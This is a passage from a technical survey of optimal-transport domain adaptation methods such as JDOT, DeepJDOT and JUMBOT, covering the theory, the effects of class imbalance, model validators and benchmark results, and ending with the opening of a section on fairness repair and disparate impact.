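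### Where the experiments leave the theorem

The proof requires a bounded, symmetric loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, and a matching cost that is a true distance. The 2017 experiments instead used squared Euclidean distance for the inputs and either squared loss or hinge loss for the labels.

Step 1 fails for squared loss, which violates the triangle inequality. The loss between labels 0 and 1 is 1, but the losses from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 add up to only $0.25+0.25=0.5$. The squared hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yf)^2$, fails in the same way, since it is 4 between the labels 1 and −1 but only 1 between either of them and 0. Squared input distance does less harm because only step 6 applies the triangle inequality to inputs, so step 6 fails but steps 1 to 5 still hold.

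The theorem is still relevant to practice. Koç, Soen and colleagues (2025) note in *Domain Adaptation and Entanglement* that an approximate triangle inequality is enough for a related bound, with some changes to the result. Squared loss satisfies one, since $(a+b)^2\le 2a^2+2b^2$. The constants get larger, so the theorem explains what has to go right but gives no usable error figure for the published experiments.

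### What unlabelled target data cannot settle

A better algorithm would not remove the problem in the four-point example. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied every possible learner that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. They considered three assumptions:

- The source and target input distributions are close, judged by the regions on which two predictors in the chosen class can disagree.
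- Some predictor in the class has a low error on both domains.
- Covariate shift holds, so the same input has the same label distribution in both domains.

Covariate shift together with either one of the other assumptions is not enough to guarantee a low target error. For any learner, there are source and target distributions that satisfy both assumptions but give the learner a target error of at least one half, with probability at least one half. The proof constructs two target labellings that both fit everything the learner sees but are opposite on every target point. The learner's errors under the two labellings add up to 1, so at least one of the errors is at least one half.

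In one example, points lie along a line with a small gap $\xi$ between neighbours. The odd-numbered points are the source, all in class 0, and the even-numbered points are the target, all in class 1. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both domains, and the input distributions are almost the same. JDOT would pair each target point with a neighbouring source point and label it 0. Its objective would be $\alpha\xi$, which is close to zero, but every target label would be wrong.

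Similar input distributions and a good common predictor are together enough for a guarantee, but then ordinary training on the source already works. JDOT is of most interest when the inputs have shifted a lot, and in that case the 2010 theorems rule out any guarantee from covariate shift and a good common predictor alone. The user must also assume that matches with low transport cost join points of the same class, as the Lipschitzness condition requires.

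More data helps only partly. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions about how the domains relate, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are usually easy to collect.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) examines methods that transform the inputs until the source and target look the same. In its counterexample, the source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, with class 1 above −0.5, and the target inputs from 1 to 2, with class 1 below 1.5. The rule "class 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies both domains correctly. Adding 1 to the source and subtracting 1 from the target makes the input distributions identical, but class 1 is now the upper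 half of the source and the lower half of the target. Any classifier is then wrong at each point in exactly one domain, so its source and target errors add up to 1.

JDOT on the original inputs does no better. With squared distance, the optimal coupling moves every source point up by 2, onto a target point of the opposite class. The resulting predictor, a threshold at 1.5, has zero label loss but misclassifies every target point.

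Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower limit for the case where class frequencies differ. If $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1, then the errors of a shared classifier satisfy

$$\mathrm{err}_S+\mathrm{err}_T\ge\tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(\text{labels})-d_{JS}(\text{features})\big)^2$$

whenever the label distance is at least as large as the feature distance. Aligning the features perfectly therefore makes the limit as high as possible. For a source with 50 per cent cats and a target with 20 per cent, it comes to only about 4 per cent. Simple counting gives a stronger result. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier predicts the same share of cats in both, so its two errors must add up to at least 30 per cent.

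The same counting applies to JDOT. A coupling moves all the source mass, so the transported labels keep the source's class shares. A predictor that fits them exactly would label half of these target animals as cats, and would be wrong on at least 30 per cent of all the animals. Partial and reweighted transport, which the next section covers, are meant to relax this constraint on class shares.

Zhao and colleagues trained a domain-adversarial network in experiments on three digit-image datasets with different class frequencies. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then declined, while source accuracy kept improving, so someone watching only source accuracy would have trained for too long.

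Neural versions of JDOT have a further weakness, because they measure distance between features that the network is still learning. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that the standard bounds hold only for a fixed representation and do not account for information lost when a network maps different inputs to the same features. If a network merges inputs from two classes, the best common predictor gets worse during training, but no term in the JDOT objective necessarily increases.

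### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Most studies still aim to reduce the source error and the distance between distributions, according to a review of the field, *Optimal transport meets speech* (2026). Koç and colleagues isolated what this leaves out. For a loss that is a true distance and a predictor whose outputs cover every possible value, they proved that

$$\mathrm{err}_T(f)\le \mathrm{err}_S(f)+W_1(\text{source outputs},\text{target outputs})+E_y(f).$$

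The coupling pairs source outputs with target outputs, and the last term, called entanglement, is the average difference between the true labels of the paired points. It plays a similar role to the penalty in the JDOT bound, and computing it requires target labels. Training that pulls paired points closer can increase entanglement if the pairs are wrong.

They also tested JDOT on six changes of domain. The last column of the table shows the target accuracy of a network trained with labels from both domains, which indicates how good a common predictor could be.

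| Source to target | No adaptation | JDOT | Labels from both domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS (handwritten digits) | 83.8% | 87.1% | 94.7% |
| USPS to MNIST | 71.4% | 89.3% | 98.0% |
| MNIST to MNIST-M (altered digit images) | 47.5% | 69.3% | 96.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) to MNIST | 64.9% | 48.0% | 99.1% |
| Portraits, 1905–1974 to 1974–2013 | 86.3% | 85.2% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs to corrupted copies | 37.7% | 10.0% | 83.8% |

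JDOT helped on three tasks and hurt on three, although a good common predictor existed for all six. On the CIFAR-10 task, its source accuracy was also 10 per cent, the level of guessing among ten classes, so a user would have noticed that training had failed. The house-number task is more worrying because source accuracy was 90.4 per cent, against 91.2 without adaptation, and a user could not have told from it that target accuracy had dropped by 17 points. With a different network, JDOT did better than no adaptation on the same task, at 68.7 per cent against 64.4.

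A second experiment tracked the measurable part of the bound, the source error plus the distance between outputs, for a method that minimises only those two. This sum was lower on the portraits than on one digit task (0.11 against 0.23), but target accuracy was also lower (79.6 per cent against 91.7 per cent). Entanglement was higher on the portraits (0.33 against 0.08). The comparison is rough because the tasks have different numbers of classes.

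Koç and colleagues then looked for assumptions that keep entanglement small. One is gradual shift: each target class is a mixture of pieces, the first close to the source version of that class and each later piece close to the one before. In their follow-up, *Incorporating Importance Weighting in Optimal Transport Based Domain Alignment*, they add a margin assumption, under which the classifier's outputs for different source classes are almost always at least a distance $m$ apart. If each step of the gradual shift is at most $m/4$, they prove that

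$$\mathrm{err}_T(f)\le\rho\,\big(\mathrm{err}_S(f)+\lambda'\,W_1(\text{source outputs},\text{target outputs})\big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest ratio of a class's target frequency to its source frequency, and $\lambda'$ grows with the number of steps. Under these assumptions, a low value of the measurable objective implies a low target error.

The drifting sensor shows why intermediate steps help. Suppose the target also contains records from earlier in the drift, at 0.5 and 1 for the lower group and 2.5 and 3 for the upper one. The source classes are 2 apart, and each step is 0.5, exactly a quarter of that. If the predictor's output is simply the reading, class 0 can reach 1.5 in three small steps. The reversed labelling would need class 0 to jump from 0 to 2.5 or beyond, which gradual shift rules out. The intermediate records do not prove that the drift was gradual, but they make it much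 easier to believe.

*A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) gives conditions under which several labelled sources determine the target's joint distribution. The relation between labels and inputs must vary across all the domains in only a few ways, and the sources must differ enough to show what those ways are. A single source, as in JDOT, provides no such variation.

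Methods that use the predictor's own labels on the target are still vulnerable to errors in those labels. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) addresses domains whose sets of classes differ. It measures the difference between joint distributions with a chi-square divergence instead of transport, and fills in the missing target labels with progressively updated predictions. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) aligns features within each condition, also using estimated target conditions, and acknowledges that its analysis alone does not guarantee a lower target error.

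Zhang, Liu and Cloninger (2025), in *OT Score*, criticise existing theory for relying on quantities that are too hard to compute, and propose a transport-based confidence score that needs no target labels. Such a score can help identify doubtful predictions, but it cannot reveal the reversed labels in the four-point example, because any score computed from the same data has the same value whichever labelling is true.

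### Questions for someone who knows the data

Ben-David and colleagues wanted assumptions that a domain expert could judge for a concrete task, and thought that very few of those in use qualified. The terms of the JDOT bound do translate into questions that such a person can often answer:

- **Did all the classes move in much the same way, or could two of them have changed places?** The Lipschitzness penalty is small when the coupling pairs source and target cases of the same class. If a sensor adds the same amount to every reading and the classes stay as common as before, matching by squared distance pairs each class with itself, however large the drift. In the four-point example, the reversed labels would mean that the two classes had swapped their order on the line.
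- **Do the labels mean the same thing in both settings?** If "expensive" depends on the city, no single rule based on floor area can be right in both cities, and the best common predictor has a large error.
- **Could the process that produces the labels have changed?** *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) treats this formally, by listing the mechanisms that may differ between domains. If the one that produces the label from the input is on the list, the source and target may disagree about the labels entirely, and no adaptation is possible without target labels.
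- **Are the classes about as common in the target as in the source?** If not, matching all the mass forces some errors.
- **Did the change happen in stages, and do records from the stages in between exist?**

A user can check the predictor's labels with a few labelled target points. In the four-point example, one label is enough if the two labellings in the table are the only possibilities. In general, the points should be a random sample of the target and should not be used in training. A predictor that is wrong on at least half of the target has less than a one in a thousand chance of labelling all ten of ten such points correctly. If it labels all of thirty points correctly, the user can be 95 per cent confident that its error on the target is at most 10 per cent.

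Choosing between JDOT and the unadapted classifier takes even fewer labels, because only the points where they disagree matter. Suppose there are two classes and they disagree on 200 of 2,000 target points. The user labels 20 of the 200, chosen at random, and JDOT is right on 15. If the two classifiers were equally good, a result at least that favourable to JDOT would occur about 2 per cent of the time.

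If more target labels are available, the user can also train on some of them. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues, 2010) shows how to weight the source error against the target error based on the distance between the domains, the two sample sizes and the complexity of the predictor class. The resulting bound is never looser than the one for training on the target labels alone.

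## Large datasets, unequal classes and settings chosen without labels

JDOT's coupling has one entry for every pair of examples from the two datasets. The SVHN house-number photographs include 73,212 training images, and the MNIST handwritten digits include 60,000. The coupling between them would have about 4.4 billion entries and take up 35 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry, and JDOT would have to recompute it in every round. DeepJDOT, the 2018 neural version of JDOT, instead computes small couplings between random batches of images.

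DeepJDOT also measures the distance between features, the numbers that a late layer of the network passes to the final classifier, instead of the squared difference between raw pixels. Pixel differences are a poor guide to whether two images show the same digit, because a new background changes almost every pixel, while turning a 3 into an 8 changes only a few.

### The loss and the training steps

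Let $g$ be the part of the network that turns an image into features, and $f$ the classifier that turns features into a label. For a batch of $m$ source and $m$ target images, the loss is

$$\frac1m\sum_i L\big(y_i,f(g(x_i^s))\big)+\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\Big(\alpha\,\|g(x_i^s)-g(x_j^t)\|^2+\lambda_t\,L\big(y_i,f(g(x_j^t))\big)\Big).$$

- The source loss $L(y_i,f(g(x_i^s)))$ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It keeps the classifier accurate on the source. It also prevents a useless solution in which every image has the same features and the distance term is zero, because such a network could not classify the source images.
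- The distance term pulls the features of matched images together. In the original JDOT the points stay where they are, but here they move during training.
- The label term trains the classifier to give each target image the labels of the source images matched to it, as in the original JDOT.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw $m$ source images, with equally many from each class, and $m$ target images at random.
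2. Fill in the $m\times m$ cost table from the current features and predictions, and solve the transport problem exactly.
3. Hold the coupling fixed and take one gradient step, a small change to the weights of $f$ and $g$ that lowers the loss.
4. Draw a new batch and start again.

With $m=500$, the size *DeepJDOT* uses for digits, each coupling has 250,000 entries. Step 3 weighs the distance and label terms against the source loss, so the user must choose both $\alpha$ and $\lambda_t$, not only their ratio. The digit experiments used $\alpha=0.001$ and $\lambda_t=0.0001$.

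The table gives target accuracy on four digit tasks. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits on patches of photographs.

| Method | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST | SVHN to MNIST | MNIST to MNIST-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 94.8% | 59.6% | 60.7% | 60.8% |
| Domain-adversarial network | 95.7% | 90.0% | 70.8% | 75.4% |
| Small batches, pixel distance | 93.6% | 90.5% | 67.6% | 66.7% |
| DeepJDOT | 95.7% | 96.4% | 96.7% | 92.4% |
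| Trained on target labels | 95.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 96.8% |

Pixel distance worked fairly well between the two collections of plain handwritten digits, but much less well on house numbers and digits with altered backgrounds. All three terms of the loss contributed to accuracy. On the MNIST-M task, accuracy fell from 92.4 per cent to 73.6 without the source loss and to 82.3 without the label term.

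DeepJDOT also averaged 50.7 per cent on Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of object in four visual styles, against 45.5 for the best competitor. In the 2017 VisDA challenge, where models are adapted from computer renderings to photographs, it raised accuracy from 28.0 to 66.9 per cent and ranked sixth. These were strong results for 2018, but they depend on the set-up. In the tests described in the previous section, Koç and colleagues measured only 48.0 per cent for JDOT on the SVHN task.

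### Wrong matches when class frequencies differ

The previous section showed that a predictor that fits the transported labels exactly is wrong on at least 30 per cent of the target when the source has two equal classes and the target has an 80/20 split. The errors come from the coupling. With equal mass per point, class A in the target must receive 0.8 of the mass, but class A in the source can supply only 0.5, so even the best possible coupling takes the other 0.3 from class B:

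| Mass moved | To target class A (0.8) | To target class B (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| From source class A (0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| From source class B (0.5) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of class $k$ in the source and the target, the smallest possible mismatch is $1-\sum_k\min(p_k,q_k)$.

The share of wrong predictions can be lower than the share of wrong mass. If the mass were spread evenly, every target point in class A would get five-eighths of its mass from A and three-eighths from B, and the majority label would be correct. An exact coupling rarely spreads mass so evenly. If each target point gets its mass from a single class, three-eighths of the class A points receive only B labels. In DeepJDOT, the distance term then pulls the features of these points towards class B, which makes the same mistake more likely in the next batch.

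DeepJDOT draws the same number of source images from each class, so its source batches are balanced whatever the class proportions of the source dataset. When the target classes are unequal, it has to match some target images with source images of a different class.

Small batches produce the same error by chance, even when the full datasets have identical class frequencies. Suppose that both domains are half A and half B and that each batch has $m$ random points from each. The two batches usually contain different numbers of A points, and the average share of mass that must go to the wrong class is

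$$\binom{2m}{m}\Big/4^m\approx\frac{0.56}{\sqrt m}.$$

This is 50 per cent for batches of one, 18 per cent for ten, 5.6 per cent for a hundred and 2.5 per cent for five hundred. Averaging over many batches does not remove the error, because the average of many small couplings differs from the full coupling. With batches of one, for example, every source point matches every target point equally often, however far apart they are.

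With more classes, small batches force more of the mass to go to the wrong class. With 65 equally common classes, one source image per class and 65 random target images, the share is more than a third. DeepJDOT's batches for Office-Home had 3,250 images per domain, or 50 per class, which reduces the share to about 6 per cent. But an average Office-Home domain contains only about 3,900 images, so batches this large lose most of the advantage of small ones.

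According to *DeepJDOT*, these extra connections may also act as a useful regulariser, because they spread mass among neighbouring points. But *Optimal transport meets noisy label robust loss and MixUp regularization* (2022) associates them with negative transfer, where the predictor performs worse with adaptation than without it.

### Changing the class weights of the source

One remedy is to reweight the source points so that the source has the same class frequencies as the target. If the share $h_k$ of each class $k$ in the target were known, each source point in that class would get mass $h_k/n_k$, where $n_k$ is the number of source points in the class. In the example, the class A points would have a total mass of 0.8 and the class B points 0.2, so no mass would have to move between classes.

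The shares are unknown, so they have to come from the unlabelled data. JCPOT, the method of *Optimal Transport for Multi-source Domain Adaptation under Target Shift* (2018), estimates them while it aligns the domains. For a single source, the idea is to choose the shares that make transport cheapest:

$$\min_{h}\ \min_{\gamma}\ \sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\|x_i^s-x_j^t\|^2\quad\text{with row totals } h_{y_i}/n_{y_i}\text{ and equal column totals.}$$

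With several sources, JCPOT looks for one set of class shares that suits them all. It uses a Wasserstein barycentre, which is the distribution with the lowest total transport cost to a set of others.

This works when the classes have hardly moved. Suppose the source has class A at 0 and class B at 2, and the target has 80 per cent of its points at 0.5 and 20 per cent at 2.5. Weighting the source classes equally gives a mean squared transport distance of 0.85, while weighting them 0.8 and 0.2 gives the minimum, 0.25.

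JCPOT assumes that the domains differ only in their class proportions, so it fails on the drifting sensor from the earlier sections, where the source records are at 0 and 2 and the target records at 1.5 and 3.5. Equal class shares give a transport cost of 2.25, while giving all the mass to the source record at 2 lowers it to 1.25. The optimal solution therefore puts both target records in class 1, the same mistake the unadapted classifier makes. JDOT labelled these records correctly because each source record had to keep its mass, so the one in class 0 had to be matched to a target record.

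### Relaxing the mass constraints

Unbalanced transport removes the fixed row and column totals and adds a penalty for departing from them:

$$\min_{\gamma\ge0}\ \sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\gamma_{ij}+\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\log\gamma_{ij}+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma\mathbf 1\,\|\,a)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma^\top\mathbf 1\,\|\,b).$$

Here $\gamma\mathbf 1$ and $\gamma^\top\mathbf 1$ are the row and column totals, $a$ and $b$ are the masses they should have, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum(p\log(p/q)-p+q)$ measures how far the totals are from those masses. *Improving Mini-batch Optimal Transport via Partial Transportation* (2021) describes JUMBOT as DeepJDOT with this problem in place of ordinary transport.

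The number $\tau$ determines which matches disappear. In the 50/50 and 80/20 example, let every match within a class cost $c_0$ and every match between classes cost $c_1$, and ignore the entropy term. Without any mass between classes, the best plan moves mass in proportion to $\sqrt{0.5\times0.8}$ for class A and $\sqrt{0.5\times0.2}$ for class B. Starting from that plan, a small amount of mass from source class B to target class A changes the objective by $c_1-c_0-\tau\log2$ per unit. The wrong matches therefore disappear when

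$$c_1-c_0>0.69\,\tau.$$

Unbalanced transport behaves like ordinary transport when $\tau$ is too large, so the forced mismatch returns, and it fails on the drifting sensor when $\tau$ is too small. With squared distances, the record at 1.5 receives a share $1-e^{-2/\tau}$ of its mass from the wrong class, which exceeds one half when $\tau$ is below about 2.9. If the target instead had its classes at 0 and 2, with an 80/20 split, $\tau$ would have to be below about 5.8 to avoid the forced mismatch. A value of 4 handles both cases, but a user without labels could not know that.

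Partial transport has a similar setting, the fraction $s$ of the total mass to move. Its only other requirement is that no point sends or receives more than its own mass. In the 50/50 and 80/20 example, $s=0.7$ is ideal because 0.5 of the mass can stay within class A and 0.2 within class B. A larger value forces some mass to move between classes, and a smaller one leaves out useful matches. The best value again depends on the unknown class shares.

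*MMD-Regularized Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2020) reports that JUMBOT outperforms earlier transport methods, and improves on JUMBOT by replacing its KL penalty with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that compares the average similarity of points within and between two sets. This raised accuracy from 91.5 to 95.0 per cent on the task from MNIST-M to USPS. The researchers tuned their settings on the task from USPS to MNIST and reused them on the other digit tasks, but a user with one new pair of datasets has no similar task to tune on.

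### Weighting several sources

When there are several labelled sources, the simplest way to use JDOT is to pool them, but a source that is very unlike the target then counts as much as a similar one. Turrisi, Flamary and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-source Domain Adaptation via Weighted Joint Distributions Optimal Transport*, learn a weight $w_j$ for each source together with the predictor:

$$\min_{w,f}\ W\Big(\hat P_t^f,\ \sum_j w_j\hat P_{s,j}\Big),\qquad w_j\ge0,\ \sum_j w_j=1.$$

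$W$ is the minimum transport cost over all couplings, using the JDOT cost on inputs and labels, $\hat P_t^f$ is the target with predicted labels, and $\hat P_{s,j}$ is the $j$-th source. In an illustration with four rotated versions of the same data, the method gave a weight of one half to each of the two sources nearest the target and zero to the others.

The weights can also correct class frequencies, since mixing sources with different frequencies produces new ones. If one source is 90 per cent class A and another is 50 per cent, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a mixture that is 80 per cent A. Any mixture of these two must be between 50 and 90 per cent A. Treating each class as a separate source avoids that limit, and the weights are then the class shares.

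The original alternation, which solves completely for one unknown at a time, often got stuck in poor solutions once the weights were added. Turrisi and colleagues therefore start from equal weights and alternate between one small gradient step on the predictor and one on the weights. After each step on the weights, they replace them with the nearest set of non-negative weights that add up to 1.

### Classes that exist in only one domain

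In the extreme case of unequal classes, one domain has no examples of a class. In partial domain adaptation the source has classes that the target lacks, and in open-set domain adaptation the target has classes that the source lacks. Ordinary optimal transport must match every point, so it matches all the points in these classes to points of the wrong class.

In the partial case, source points in the extra classes can be given smaller weights. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Partial Domain Adaptation via Importance Sampling-based Shift Correction* that estimated weights are rarely exactly zero, so the extra classes still influence training. Their method instead builds a new training set whose class frequencies match those estimated for the target. Each new example is a blend $\theta x_1+(1-\theta)x_2$ of two source examples from the same class, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1.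 Blending makes each class more compact and gives the network examples that were not in the original source.

Another approach prevents matches between different classes altogether. Ren, Guo and Yan (2026), in *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift*, multiply the transport cost by a mask:

$$M_{ij}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the two labels are the same,}\\ \infty&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

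The target labels in the mask are the network's own predictions. The method relaxes the mass constraint only for the domain that has the extra classes. Each of the $n$ points in the other domain must send exactly $1/n$ of the mass, and the $m$ points in the domain with extra classes can receive different amounts. A point's score is the equal share minus the amount it receives,

$$s_j=\frac1m-\sum_i\gamma_{ij}.$$

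A point with a negative score probably belongs to a shared class. The method treats a point as belonging to an extra class if its score exceeds $1/(2m)$, meaning it received less than half an equal share. For example, if four points receive 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, the equal share is 0.25. The last point has a score of 0.15, above the limit of 0.125, so the method assigns it to an extra class. Training then pulls matched points from shared classes together and pushes the extra classes away.

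The reasoning requires that, among points with the same predicted label, those from shared classes are closer to their counterparts than those from extra classes are. This is weaker than requiring the extra classes to be outliers in the whole dataset. The user also has to know in advance which domain has the extra classes. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* allows extra classes in both domains and separates them gradually, starting with the target examples the predictor is most confident about.

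On Office-Home with 25 of the 65 classes in the target, Ren and colleagues reached 78.7 per cent accuracy, against 61.7 for a domain-adversarial network that ignored the missing classes. In the open-set version they scored 70.3 on a combined measure of accuracy on shared and unknown classes, slightly below the best competitor's 70.7. The mask increases a risk already present in JDOT's label term. If the four-point example starts with reversed labels, the mask rules out the correct matches, so no weight on distance can undo the mistake.

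### Scoring models without target labels

A user of any of these methods must choose settings such as $\alpha$, $\tau$, $s$, the batch size and the number of training steps. Ordinary cross-validation would need target labels. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes the substitute, a validator, which is a function that gives each trained model a score without using target labels. The user keeps the model with the best score. Common validators include:

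- Importance weighting: the accuracy on labelled source examples, weighted as in the correction for covariate shift, $\frac1{n_s}\sum_i\frac{P_t(x_i)}{P_s(x_i)}\mathbf 1[f(x_i)=y_i]$.
- Deep embedded validation: the same calculation on the network's features, with a correction that makes the estimate less variable.
- Prediction entropy: the average uncertainty of the predictions on the target, $-\frac1{n_t}\sum_j\sum_k p_{jk}\log p_{jk}$, where $p_{jk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for point $j$. Lower is better.
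- MixVal: a test of whether predictions on mixtures of target inputs agree with the predicted labels of the inputs in the mixture.
- Circular validation: the method from the earlier section that adapts to the target and back, then checks the source labels.

Each one fails in some cases. A model that puts every target point in the same class with complete confidence has zero entropy, the best possible score. In the four-point example, a completely confident predictor has zero entropy whether its labels are correct or reversed. Importance weighting fails in that example because the source inputs 0 and 2 never occur in the target, so all the weights are zero. It also assumes covariate shift.

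The lack of an agreed method also makes published results hard to compare. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), which sets out deep embedded validation, a technique from 2019, notes that adaptation papers choose their models in different ways, so the same method can show very different results from one paper to the next. The organisers of the VisDA challenge, in which DeepJDOT competed, could not release the test labels, so as a compromise they gave entrants a labelled dataset, different from both the source and the target, for choosing models.

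### JDOT and DeepJDOT in an independent benchmark

Lalou and colleagues' benchmark, in which JDOT ranked slightly below no adaptation, tested methods with classical classifiers on four simulated datasets as well as the eight real ones. They split each dataset into training and test parts five times, used validators on the training part to choose the settings, and measured accuracy on the test part.

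Among the validators, circular validation gave scores that correlated best with true target accuracy, at 0.71, followed by importance weighting at 0.56 and MixVal at 0.34. Deep embedded validation, prediction entropy and soft neighbourhood density, which measures how similar the target predictions are to each other, had correlations of at most 0.06. Even circular validation and importance weighting were unreliable for individual models, since a model with a score near 1 from either could have any accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent.

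On the simulated data, JDOT performed as its assumptions suggest. When the inputs within each class had changed, it raised accuracy from 66 to 82 per cent, the level of a classifier trained on target labels. When only the class frequencies had changed, accuracy fell from 85 to 58 per cent. The results on the real datasets were mostly worse than no adaptation:

| Dataset | No adaptation | JDOT | Trained on target labels |
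|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 (photographs, 31 classes) | 65% | 60% | 89% |
| Office-Home (images, 65 classes) | 56% | 42% | 80% |
| MNIST and USPS (digits) | 54% | 59% | 96% |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 59% | 79% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews (text) | 70% | 67% | 73% |
| Mushrooms (tables) | 72% | 65% | 100% |
| Phishing (tables) | 91% | 79% | 97% |
| Brain signals | 55% | 47% | 64% |

JDOT helped on two datasets out of eight. The comparison put JDOT at a disadvantage because it had to use a support vector machine, while the baseline could use whichever of three kinds of classifier suited the dataset best. But the benchmark also slightly favoured every adaptation method, including JDOT, because it chose one validator for each method based on the method's average target accuracy. For JDOT it chose importance weighting.

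A transport method that treats both domains as Gaussian, and so needs only a linear map, had the best average rank, 4.06 against 10.66 for no adaptation. The researchers recommend simple linear methods like this one when the type of shift is unknown.

DeepJDOT did much better than JDOT in a separate comparison of neural methods on four of the real datasets:

| Dataset | No adaptation | DeepJDOT | Trained on target labels |
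|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and USPS | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Office-31 | 77% | 82% | 96% |
| Office-Home | 58% | 62% | 83% |
| Brain signals | 54% | 54% | 56% |

DeepJDOT had the second-best average rank, 2.92, behind MCC (2.38), a method that penalises confusion between classes in the target predictions. Its gains of four or five points are consistent but much smaller than those in the original paper. They are also less certain than the results for JDOT, because the benchmark used only one test split for neural methods. The benchmark used prediction entropy as the validator for DeepJDOT, although this measure had almost no correlation with accuracy in the larger comparison.

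A later and larger study of validators supports the same conclusion, although it did not include JDOT or DeepJDOT. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained more than 80,000 models for brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal images, using ten adaptation methods, and scored them with 13 validators. Across eleven pairs of domains, the most accurate model for each pair averaged 84.5 per cent, close to the 87.5 per cent of models trained on target labels. The model chosen using the best validator for each pair averaged 78.2 per cent. A user without target labels would do worse, because identifying the best validator for a pair requires those labels.

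No validator was reliable. On the same pair of domains, one score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy among models from one method and −0.42 among models from another. Comparing models from different methods was even harder. On one pair of brain-scan datasets, source accuracy correlated at 0.57 with target accuracy within a single method, but at −0.04 across all methods.

Part of the gap may be a statistical artefact. The brain-scan validation sets had only about 100 scans, and the highest of more than a thousand noisy accuracies is usually an overestimate. But the largest gap, 10.6 points, occurred on the chest X-ray sets, which are much larger.

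Xiong and colleagues also tried labelling a few target examples and choosing the model that did best on them. With labels for 25 brain scans and for 5 per cent of the images in the other datasets, the average rose to 79.5 per cent. With labels for five scans and 1 per cent of the images, it was 74.8 per cent, worse than the best validator. Averaging the predictions of many selected models gave 78.0 per cent without any target labels, but on one pair of X-ray datasets this method reached only 55.1 per cent, compared with 82.9 per cent for the best single model.

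### A recent applied comparison

*Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) compares DeepJDOT with alternatives on the task of identifying the radioactive isotopes in a sample from its gamma spectrum, a record of the energies of the gamma rays it emits. Labelled measurements are expensive, so the study trained its networks on more than a million simulated spectra and adapted them to three targets. One target came from a second simulator and contained mixtures of up to 14 isotopes. The other two were real measurements of single isotopes, with 15,091 spectra from a lanthanum bromide detector and 10,440 from a sodium iodide detector.

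The researchers combined five network designs with seven adaptation methods. For each combination, they ran 100 trials to find good settings, then trained ten models with different random seeds. The table gives test results averaged over the five designs. For mixtures, the score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the predicted proportions match the true ones.

| Method | Second simulator (score) | Lanthanum bromide (accuracy) | Sodium iodide (accuracy) |
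|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.64 | 76.7% | 76.4% |
| DeepJDOT | 0.57 | 80.9% | 84.2% |
| Matching by maximum mean discrepancy | 0.64 | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Domain-adversarial network | 0.67 | 91.4% | 89.7% |
| Trained on target labels | 0.89 | 100% | 100% |

DeepJDOT improved results on both real detectors, but it ranked sixth of the seven methods on one and fifth on the other. On the second simulator it ranked last, partly because one of the five network designs scored only 0.39. Only one design did better there with DeepJDOT than without adaptation, and the margin was negligible. The two methods that compare only feature distributions, without using labels, beat DeepJDOT on all three targets.

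The study kept the target validation labels available to compare the methods. If these labels were also used to choose settings, the results show what each method can achieve with good settings, and a laboratory without labelled measurements would probably get worse results.

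## Moving two groups to a common distribution

Basic fairness repair needs only one dataset. The analyst splits the records by the protected attribute $S$, treats the two groups as two distributions and moves both to a common one. If the repaired features have the same distribution in both groups, any classifier that uses only those features selects the same share of each group.

### Measures of the difference between groups

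Let $g$ be a classifier that returns 1 for a favourable decision, such as an invitation to an interview, and let group 0 be the group that gets fewer of them. Disparate impact compares the two rates:

$$\mathrm{DI}(g)=\frac{\Pr(g(X)=1\mid S=0)}{\Pr(g(X)=1\mid S=1)}.$$

If 30 per cent of group 0 and 50 per cent of group 1 get an interview, the ratio of the two rates is 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has advocated, a ratio of 0.8 or less counts as disparate impact. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues point out in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) that disparate impact is not illegal in itself, because an employer can argue that the business needs the requirement that causes it.

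Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Commission is close to withdrawing its decades-old hiring guidelines, and Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a case on disparate impact is on its way to the Supreme Court. Researchers still use the ratio as a standard measure.

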